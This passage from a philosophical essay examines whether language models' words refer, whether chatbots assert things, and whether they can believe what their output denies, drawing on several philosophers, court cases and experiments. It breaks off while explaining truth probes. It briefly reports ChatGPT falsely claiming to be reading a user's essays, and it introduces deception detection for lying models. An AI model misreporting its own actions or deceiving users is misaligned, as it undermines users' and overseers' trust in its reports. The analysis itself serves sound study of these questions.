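In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that the octopus argument misdescribes the text. In their example, Luke sends you the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He read this in a very short article and knows nothing else about Peano. The sentence is false because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano. So Luke's "Peano" must refer to Peano. If it referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the sentence would be true.

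Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, yet he can refer to Peano by name. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace a sentence containing Peano's name in sand, no such chain would connect it to him.

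Ordinary nouns can work this way too. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has still said something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches. Putnam's explanation, which Mandelkern and Linzen adopt, is that she defers to people who know the difference.

The strings in a model's training text have histories of this kind. People who wrote "Madrid" were using a name that leads back to the city, whether or not the model has any access to that history. The octopus likewise learned "coconut" from two people who had handled coconuts, so an externalist could say that its word refers to coconuts even though the octopus wouldn't recognise one.

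Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, not on whether it has experienced the things it produces words for. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. To support their argument, they describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would agree that he was referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy is a person, presumably with thoughts and wishes, so his case can't show that reference is possible without them.

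### Napoleon the aardvark

Mandelkern and Linzen rely on Kripke's account of names, but Kripke also required that a speaker intend to keep using a name for the same thing. Someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon lacks that intention, because he is giving the emperor's name to something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that borrowing a word's reference requires such an intention as well as a history of use.

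Mandelkern and Linzen think this is most plausibly an implicit intention to use words as the community does. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. It also can't require conscious thoughts about a linguistic community, since small children use names successfully without any. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against asking more of models than of children.

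Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to go along with other speakers wouldn't settle which kind of bat someone is talking about. They think even an implicit intention requires a concept. In their version of the Peano story, Lucy reads the false claim on a web page and acquires a concept of Peano, which later leads her to say his name. If she called her aardvark "Peano", explaining her new use of the word would require a second concept. They deny that models have concepts like these.

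The aardvark case shows that a new intention can cut a name off from its history, but not that a name loses its reference when there is no intention at all. A rule that words keep their reference until someone gives them a new one would explain the case just as well, though it seems to count too much as reference. A parrot that has learned to say "Peano" hasn't given the name a new reference, yet few people would say that the parrot refers to a mathematician. So something must distinguish Luke from the parrot, and an intention is only one candidate.

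### Does "bat" always get the same vector?

Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models having concepts is technical, and it starts with how text is split into tokens. Many models use byte pair encoding, which begins with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. The resulting vocabulary is likely to include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa", and a name such as "Jackson" may become "Ja", "ck" and "son". Since these pieces needn't be words or meaningful parts of words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that tokenising destroys information about which units have meaning.

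But the software can normally join the tokens up again to recover the original text, so the information is still there in a less convenient form. People read words from printed letters, which aren't units of meaning either. Experiments can test whether a model recovers the larger units. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites a 2019 study of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained a separate, small network to read grammatical facts from BERT's internal numbers, a method known as probing. They found information about parts of speech, phrases, who does what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing, though nobody had labelled any of this in the text BERT learned from.

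Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, in either sense. This is true only of the input, where the software looks up the token's number in a table and finds one vector. Older systems such as Word2vec, from 2013, had only this kind of vector, and Grindrod notes that they represented the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money identically.

Current language models go further. At each layer of the network, attention compares the vector for "bat" with the vectors for other words in the text and gives each word a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Leaving out some steps, the result is a weighted sum:

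*new vector = w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + … + w(n)v(n)*,

where *v(j)* is the vector for word *j* and *w(j)* is its weight. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, one high for animals and one high for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" is (4, 0) and "umpire" is (0, 4). In "The cave contained a bat", if half the weight goes to "bat" itself and half to "cave", the new vector for "bat" is (2.5, 0.5). In "The umpire held a bat", with half the weight on "umpire", it is (0.5, 2.5). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, mostly without such tidy interpretations, and the model repeats the process over many layers.

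The arithmetic guarantees that the later vectors depend on the surrounding words, but not that they vary with a word's sense. Grindrod reports that the best systems for word sense disambiguation, which is deciding which sense a word has in a given sentence, now use word vectors in some form. The probing results also suggest that the later vectors reflect how a word is used in a particular text. It would be hard to tell from the single input vector for "she" whom the word refers to, yet the small network could often match such expressions using BERT's later vectors.

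So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong that a model's vectors stay the same whatever a word means, and wrong to infer from this that a model can't resolve ambiguity. Their original example is harder to answer, because a typical chatbot processes each token using only the tokens before it. If a conversation began "A bat is stuck in the window", the vector for "bat" would be computed with almost no context and might not favour either sense.

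Telling two senses of a word apart is different from intending one of them, since you can tell which kind of bat a sentence is about without wanting to say anything about bats. Probing also shows only that researchers can extract a distinction from the vectors, not that the model uses it to produce its next word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what someone says. If further experiments showed that a state specific to the animal sense led a model to output "bat", that state would meet part of their requirement, but they would still deny that it was about animals. They argue that the network only processes vectors and cannot determine whether these encode English or "the brain activity of a fish".

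Taken alone, that last argument would also imply that people's brain states aren't about anything, yet they are. Nerve cells pass on much the same kind of electrical pulse whether the signal began in the eye or the ear, and a single cell cannot detect the source. We have to explain how an internal state, in a brain or a model, gets connected to anything outside.

### What would make a vector about Madrid

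Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. It builds on a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each word leads only to other words, never to the things they stand for.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five connections that researchers call "grounding." A system can link its representation of a word to sights and movements, to other words, to entries in a database, to another speaker's interpretation, or to the thing the word refers to. They argue that only the last link solves the problem of how a representation comes to be about anything. The others connect one representation to another, so they leave open how the second one comes to be about anything.

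Some theories of how brain states represent things try to explain what links a state to the thing it represents. On these theories, the state must carry information about the thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. But a representation can be wrong, and a causal connection alone doesn't account for that, so the state must also have a function that it got from its history. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

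Text can supply the causal connection because the people who wrote about the world interacted with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study in which Bastien Liétard and colleagues tested whether models' representations of cities and countries contained geographical information. The representations predicted map coordinates, and whether two countries share a border, better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. So a representation of "Madrid" can carry some information about where Madrid is, even if the model has only processed text.

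An accurate map still doesn't determine which place it represents. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that looks just like ours, but where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical makeup. If Twin Earth had a duplicate Spain, writers there would produce the same sentences as writers in ours, and a model trained on those sentences would end up with the same numbers. The causal history of a model trained here could explain why its "Madrid" refers to our city.

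The function is harder to find. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict tokens, a task that isn't obviously about anything beyond text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire the function of matching the world in later training with human feedback, if raters reward answers for being true. Grindrod finds it odd that this comparatively small step should create meaning, since models such as GPT-3 already produced impressive text without it.

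Human feedback can still matter even if it is a small part of training, just as a signature is a small part of the work of producing a cheque, but the cheque is worthless without it. A bigger difficulty is that raters also reward agreement and praise. Their feedback can give a model the function of matching the facts only as far as they know or check those facts.

### Borrowing other people's language

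Grindrod thinks this search starts from the wrong kind of theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply theories of how minds represent things, but he proposes using theories of how words represent them. A mind may need its own connection to the world, but someone using an existing language can rely on connections other people have made.

Grindrod takes one such theory from the British philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans says each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name, some of which may be false. Producers can add to this information because they have their own access to the thing named and can recognise it, as the residents of Madrid can with Madrid. Consumers depend on information that others have supplied, as everyone now alive does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers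 too, since they have stored a great deal of information about names and can restate it flexibly when asked. Unlike people, they are consumers of every name they use.

Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many people and places share names. Grindrod drops this requirement. He mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. On that proposal, "bat" in a chatbot's reply could refer to the animal because the next few messages are about wings. The chatbot would not need an intention, but a reader might have to wait to find out what the reply meant.

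Grindrod's other theory comes from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that people keep reproducing a word because it serves speakers and hearers. Each new use gets its function from this history, even if it fails to perform that function. The function of a statement, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. Grindrod suggests that a language model's output, unlike an ant's trail, is part of such a history, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons why people used words where they did. He doubts that this is true of a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before.

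It isn't clear how much sensitivity would be enough, and a photocopier's copies mean what the originals mean even though the machine has none. Grindrod also accepts that his account needs more work for words such as "that", because what they refer to often depends on a gesture or on something in view. He suggests that communicative intentions may be one way for words to get their meaning, and that the words language models produce get it in another way. This conclusion is modest, but it is enough to block Hattiangadi and Schoubye's inference that these words lack meaning because the models lack intentions, at least for names and ordinary nouns.

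### Images and tools

Bender and Koller limited their argument to models trained on form alone. They imagined training a model on plenty of English text and photographs, with no connection between the two, and then asking it "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" They wrote that this test would be unfair, and that the unfairness shows what the training lacks. Engineers have since trained many models on images paired with captions, so that a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar vectors. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from such data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that models learn from purely textual data doesn't apply to these models either, though their other arguments might.

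Coelho Mollo and Millière think images change less than this. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. Its representation of "football" would be connected to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a text model, it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world. The recordings would contain far more information than text, but that is a difference of degree. On this view, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to the world.

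Tools can connect a chatbot to the world more directly. A database of facts doesn't help much in principle, since its entries also need a connection to the world. But if a chatbot can request a reading from an outdoor thermometer, today's weather affects the number it receives. This puts the chatbot closer to the position of Evans's producers, although he also expected them to be able to recognise what they were talking about. It is therefore harder to say that a chatbot can only be a consumer.

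Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained only on Java programs couldn't learn what the programs do, because it would never receive their inputs and outputs. A tool that runs the programs can supply these. If engineers then train the model on the results, its training data will contain the input-output pairs that Bender and Koller said were missing.

### What understanding would add

Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference makes it possible to be wrong. Luke's message is false because his word "Peano" refers to the right man. Likewise, if "them" referred to Guinzburg's essays when ChatGPT claimed to be reading them, the claim was false and not merely empty.

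Referring to something falls far short of understanding it. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to answer a single question about him. Bender and Koller define understanding a message as working out what its sender wanted to convey, which takes more than reference. Their story also suggests practical tests. Someone who understood A's messages could pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit, notice that a catapult design wouldn't work, and think of something to do with the sticks. People have these abilities to different degrees, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. A text-only model may give good advice about catapults but have no way to pick out a coconut. When a bear is chasing A, it matters much more to her whether the advice works than whether "stick" refers to sticks.

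Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether a model itself, rather than its words, refers to anything. Words can refer to something even when the speaker doesn't. When a clerk reads a stranger's will aloud, the words may refer to a particular house, but the clerk isn't leaving the house to anyone. So even if "Peano" in a chatbot's reply refers to Peano, the chatbot hasn't necessarily made a claim about him.

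## Who, if anyone, asserts what a chatbot says?

Someone testing a microphone might say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad". Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that the sentence is meaningful, but the speaker isn't telling anyone about Chad. A geography teacher who says the same words to her class is telling them about Chad, so she asserts the sentence and the person testing the microphone doesn't. So even if a chatbot's words have meanings and refer to real places, we still have to ask whether anyone asserts them.

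### What assertion adds

Marsili's *The definition of assertion* examines the influential view that asserting something means committing yourself to its truth. This commitment changes what other people may expect of the speaker. If a teacher says that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, a pupil can ask how she knows. She shouldn't name a different city a minute later, and she should take the statement back if an atlas proves her wrong. Nobody can fairly demand any of this from the person with the microphone.

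Other philosophers start from a rule about when someone may assert something. Some think you must know that the statement is true. Others require only that you believe it, that you have good grounds for it, or that it is true. A teacher who correctly guesses the capital of Chad follows the truth rule but breaks the knowledge rule. Many of these philosophers add that an utterance only counts as an assertion if the rule applies to it, just as sliding a piece of wood across a board only counts as a chess move if the rules of chess apply. When people break the rule, others usually stop trusting what they say.

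Lying is usually thought to require assertion because that requirement separates lies from other falsehoods. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people say false things in jokes, metaphors, fiction and role play without lying, since they don't commit themselves to the truth of what they say. So if nobody asserted "I am actually reading them—every word", the sentence wasn't a lie, although somebody could still have used it to deceive Guinzburg.

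### The model as the speaker

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots assert things. People use chatbots because the output is informative often enough, and training can make informing people part of what the output is for. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words at different times. Researchers complain of hallucination when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a short story that a user asked for. If you challenge a chatbot's statement, it will usually give reasons for it or withdraw it, much as a person would.

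Some objections to the idea that chatbots make assertions concern understanding and intention, which philosophers also disagreed about in debates over meaning. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that asserting involves deciding whether to say what you believe, so a machine that can't make that decision asserts only in an impoverished sense.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, treat assertion as a social practice with two requirements. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement, because its output has only the function of being a likely continuation. Later training for correctness may give a model's output the descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model still can't be sanctioned.

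According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker can be sanctioned on this account only if people keep track of how credible it is, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human feedback during training makes a model sensitive, in a way, to people's assessments. Butlin and Viebahn, however, think that nothing can be bad for a system unless it is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

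To show why the last condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its own record of accuracy, yet few people would say it asserts the temperature.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much more than interests. It can't defend a reading or switch from reporting to joking, and it has nothing much like a belief. If engineers added these abilities one by one, they suggest, it would become less obvious that the thermometer asserts nothing. This is a good reply to the example, but interests matter for another reason. A witness who could lose her good name has a motive to check before she speaks, and hearers rely partly on that motive. A chatbot may be just as accurate, but then hearers are relying on its training.

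Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler asked what she did today may say "Zoo!" She partly understands the word and the question, and she responds to some correction, so it seems wrong to say either that she asserts as an adult does or that she does nothing like it. They think chatbots occupy a similar middle ground, with a different mix of abilities. For instance, a chatbot can defend a claim far better than a toddler can.

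The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel had already objected to the idea of partial speech acts, arguing that promising, asserting and betting don't come in degrees. Their point about betting is hard to dismiss. Someone who was half asleep when he shook hands on a ten-pound bet may have been only partly able to bet, but he either owes the money or he doesn't. Williams and Bayne make a convincing case that the abilities behind assertion develop gradually, but it doesn't follow that answerability does too. Parents, for example, don't usually hold a toddler to "Zoo!" at all.

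Cappelen and Dever suggest changing the theory of assertion instead. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts existing theories by whether they define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that go with it, and proposes looking in each for a more general notion that machines could satisfy. One candidate is that assertion is whatever kind of act gives its audience the most knowledge. Williams and Bayne answer that Cappelen and Dever would have to work out the new theory and show that it is better than the old ones for some reason other than allowing machines to assert things.

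### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Williams and Bayne also suggest that language models have implicitly learned the norms of assertion, since their output mostly conforms to them. One way to test part of this is with a sentence the British philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could easily be true, because it often rains without your knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that you present yourself as believing the first half when you assert it, then deny believing it in the second. The conflict disappears if you are only reading the first half from a worksheet.

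Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave such sentences to 12 models: 11 from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without written reasoning. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that" (the Moore version), "but that's okay" (a harmless version) and "but it isn't" (a contradictory version). They asked the models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and to answer whether it made sense.

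Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentences didn't generally make them more acceptable to the models, so the result probably didn't depend on one familiar wording.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence the same but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, while acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points. They also had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom. Those words weren't on her worksheet, and acceptance fell by 4 points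 with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

A second experiment looked at how they did it. A listener who reasons about a speaker should follow roughly this rule:

*L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)*.

Here *S(u | s)* is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* would say *u*, *P(s)* is how likely that situation was before the listener heard *u*, and *L(s | u)* is how likely the listener should consider it after hearing *u*. If a speaker would never say *u* in some situation, the product is zero, and the listener should rule that situation out.

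Zheng and colleagues had each model rate, from 0 to 10, how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations. In separate prompts, the model rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it frightens her and she believes it is unsafe. If the norm is to assert what your evidence supports, she may say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." If the norm is to assert only what you believe, she may not say this and should say that the skywalk is unsafe.

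When rating what Robin would say, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly followed the belief norm. But when interpreting what she had said, most of them treated the frightened Robin as a likely source of the sentence they had ruled out for her. The models showed this mismatch in 27 to 58 per cent of the relevant cases with reasoning switched on, depending on the family, and in 2 to 34 per cent with it off.

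The written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen and Claude models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning texts in the tests of wording and context. When Robin's sentence had no background, about 70 per cent of the texts went straight from a rule about assertion to the verdict that the sentence made no sense. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a demand on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

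These results partly support Williams and Bayne's suggestion, since the models can tell when a norm of assertion applies. But every question was about Robin, and a model can apply the rules of assertion to Robin without vouching for anything itself. To test commitment, researchers would have to follow a model's own statements and see whether it defends them, acts on them and avoids contradicting them. By this standard, ChatGPT's record with Guinzburg was mixed. It contradicted its claim to have read every word, but only after she challenged it, and an asserter ought to withdraw a false claim.

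### Which thing is "the model"?

You can hold a speaker to a statement only if you can find the same speaker again. The philosopher David Chalmers considers several things that "the model" could mean, and these can be separated from one another in ways that a person can't be.

The speaker might be the trained network, the long list of numbers that engineers produced. But the same network serves a huge number of conversations at once. It may output "yes" in one and "no" in another, so if it were a single speaker, it would constantly contradict itself. The speaker might instead be the machine that runs the network. But the company can move a conversation from one machine to another between messages, so on this view a different speaker could have written each reply Guinzburg received.

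A third candidate is the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs on one particular conversation, whatever the hardware. This fits ordinary experience better, but chatbots sometimes switch networks mid-conversation, for instance from a fast model to one that reasons at length, which would bring in a second virtual instance. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation, which continues when one instance takes over the context from another. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about his proposal, recounts his comparison of this entity to an online shopping cart. The cart may exist on many computers around the world, but it is still one cart, and shoppers can rely on finding their things in it.

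*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the virtual instance over the thread, even when the network changes. Suppose one network produced "I am actually reading them" and another produced the apology. On Chalmers's view, the same entity made the claim and took it back. On the rival view, one entity apologised for what another had done.

This makes sanctions harder to apply to a chatbot than Butlin and Viebahn's argument alone suggests. If Guinzburg stops believing what she reads in her conversation, the thread loses credibility. If she gives the reply a bad rating, OpenAI may use the rating to adjust a network that will then run in other people's conversations, but this doesn't affect the thread that made the claim. People who say that a chatbot "learns from its mistakes" are often describing a mistake made by a thread and a correction made to a network.

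### The company behind it

Many of these difficulties don't apply to companies, which last longer than conversations and can lose their reputations. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for what a machine says lies with a person or a company, or with nobody. He describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Likewise, a chatbot's words could be the assertions of whoever deploys it.

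A chatbot's output can count as the company's own assertion only if the company has said, at least in effect, that the chatbot speaks for it. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department stands behind whatever the system issues, so the notices can reasonably be treated as the department's own statements. A general-purpose chatbot is different. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and nobody at the company had a view about Guinzburg's essays or asked ChatGPT to express one.

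Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty, which Williams and Bayne take up. When a spokesperson reads from a script, only the person they represent asserts anything. But a spokesperson who answers unexpected questions, such as a press secretary, has to work out what her employer thinks. She makes her own assertions about her employer's position, and journalists can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot is more like the press secretary, because it composes its replies without a script. But then it would need the abilities required to make its own assertions, which attributing them to a company was supposed to make unnecessary.

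Companies' reactions also suggest that they don't regard their chatbots' statements as their own. After the chatbot Grok referred to itself as "MechaHitler" in 2025, its maker xAI condemned the "horrific behavior" and announced that it had reworked the system (Browning 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The company was treating Grok's posts as a product fault, and a company can be responsible for a fault without having asserted anything, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes.

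### A character in a story

When an actor on stage shouts that there is a fire, the character asserts it and the actor does not. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argues that a chatbot's replies are best understood in a similar way. On this view, the model continues the text as a certain character would, usually a helpful assistant, and the "I" in its replies refers to that character.

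In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and at the end reveals an object that fits all its answers. But if you have it produce the last reply again, it may reveal a different object that also fits. The character it plays had an object in mind, as the story requires, but the system had never settled on one. A model that writes out hidden reasoning first could settle on an object there. An experiment on deception may involve the same pretence, in which case a false statement may only be part of a role.

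Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a chatbot's output to be literally meaningless, much as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do, but thinks that users play a game of make-believe in which a character says meaningful things. His example is DOCTOR, the therapist that the 1960s program ELIZA imitated. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory doubts that she was deluded. A theatregoer who cries at a death on stage doesn't think that anyone has died, and she too might want privacy.

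On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is strictly false, because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only says things in a game of make-believe. But people can still learn facts from the game, such as when the film starts, provided the system behind the character is reliable. Mallory compares this with a calculator, which people treat as answering their questions although it only displays marks. Williams and Bayne object that models have inner states much closer to a speaker's than anything in a calculator. Mallory could accept this and say that it makes the character more convincing but no less fictional.

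The harder problem is that a user may not be pretending. Mallory accepts that some people believe they are talking to a person, and there are less extreme cases. When Guinzburg asked whether ChatGPT was reading her essays, she wanted to know what the software was doing. If someone in a theatre audience asks whether the smoke on stage is real, an actor can drop his role to answer, but the reply Guinzburg got came in the same assistant's voice as all the others.

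Users also can't expect a chatbot to mark clearly where the role ends. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports how Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about itself after being told to play various roles. When asked directly in one exchange whether it was a large language model, it said that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the researchers altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model.

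### What courts have decided

Perhaps nobody asserts what a chatbot says, but someone may still have to pay for the harm it does. Courts have to decide who is liable even if philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, made the assertion.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's actual policy, stated on another page of the site, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada's defence to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible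 for its own actions. It rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had to take reasonable care to keep its website accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another.

That reasoning makes Air Canada responsible without establishing that the airline asserted anything through its chatbot. It would apply equally to a misprinted timetable. The decision doesn't describe the chatbot's technology, which at the time may well have been simpler than ChatGPT, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

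A German court has since reached a similar result. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had given the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they didn't hold. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment was not yet final in early June (Eckert 2026, *Liability for AI*). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site. This may be harder under English law, whose traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency (Young 2026, *When chatbots mislead*).

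A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a state court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open his link, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and he soon established that the claim was false. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages, so the case would have failed even if the journalist had believed the claim.

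The ruling fits that journalist better than it fits most users. A general warning doesn't normally cancel an assertion. A weather forecaster who admits she is sometimes wrong still asserts that it will rain tomorrow, and viewers still take umbrellas. A specific warning, such as "I can't open this link", weakens an assertion much more because it removes the grounds for that particular claim. Guinzburg instead received a specific assurance that ChatGPT was reading her essays.

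*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a company that offers conversations with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to one of them, killed himself. The company argued that the characters' output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the lawsuit to continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question open.

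Even a final ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output wouldn't have shown whether chatbots assert anything, because the amendment also protects instrumental music, which makes no claims about the world. None of these courts needed to find out whether the chatbot itself believed that what it said was false. The Georgia court considered what OpenAI knew, and the Canadian tribunal asked whether Air Canada had been careful. But anyone who accuses the chatbot of lying has to address what it believed, because a lie requires a speaker who disbelieves what it says.

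## Can a model believe something its output denies?

A false sentence from a chatbot is not enough to show that it lied. If a woman tells her neighbour that the last bus leaves at ten when it leaves at nine, we can't tell from her words alone whether she misread the timetable or wants him to miss the bus. For a chatbot to have lied, something in the system would have to represent the facts correctly even though its output is false. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state could count as a belief, and their answers affect which experiments are relevant.

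### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts this view, a form of interpretationism, for practical reasons. As the paper notes, programmers already reason this way about Gemini, Google's language model. A programmer may say that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and decide from this what to write in her next message.

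Such predictions depend on desires as well as beliefs. If you know a man is thirsty and you see him walk to the fridge, you can infer that he thinks there is a drink in it. Animals' desires are usually easy to guess, since most of them want food and safety. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models, so an observer often has to guess a model's beliefs and desires together.

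We can also compare what a person says with what he does. If a man says his car is safe but won't let his children ride in it, we conclude that he doesn't believe it is safe. But a chatbot that only converses produces nothing but text, so when two of its outputs conflict, it isn't obvious which one shows what it believes.

### Belief as something inside the system

Representationalists think that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that stands for what it believes. Suppose a program looks up every reply in an enormous table that someone filled in beforehand. It might behave just as if it believed that Madrid is the capital of Spain. An interpretationist would have reason to credit it with this belief, but a representationalist would not, since the table contains only replies.

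A representation must also have a function. Williams and colleagues explain that this function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but they aren't representations because the tree doesn't use that information to guide its behaviour.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for a language model's internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

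Accuracy means that the state tracks the truth on subjects we expect the model to know well. For example, it should differ between "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Seville is the capital of Spain", and between many other such pairs.

Coherence means that the states are consistent with one another. If a model's internal state gives "Madrid is the capital of Spain" a probability of 90 per cent, it should give "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" about 10 per cent.

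Uniformity means that the same kind of state marks true sentences across different subjects. If one pattern marked true sentences about cities and an unrelated pattern marked those about chemistry, neither would be a good candidate for the model's general record of what is true.

A model uses the state if it draws on it when producing its output. Suppose researchers alter the state so that it represents Seville as the capital of Spain. If the model then sends a tourist who wants to see the capital to Seville, it was using that state.

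A model could use a belief to produce output that contradicts it. The woman at the bus stop uses her knowledge of the timetable to choose a time that is too late. If a model lied, its accurate internal state would likewise have to help produce the inaccurate sentence.

### How to train a truth probe

Researchers look for such states by probing, the method that recovered grammatical facts from BERT. A probe reads a model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. To train a probe for truth, researchers start with a large set of simple statements that they have labelled true or false. They run the model on each one and record its activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token. This gives them a long list of numbers, *x*, for each statement. They then fit a formula such as

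*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))*,
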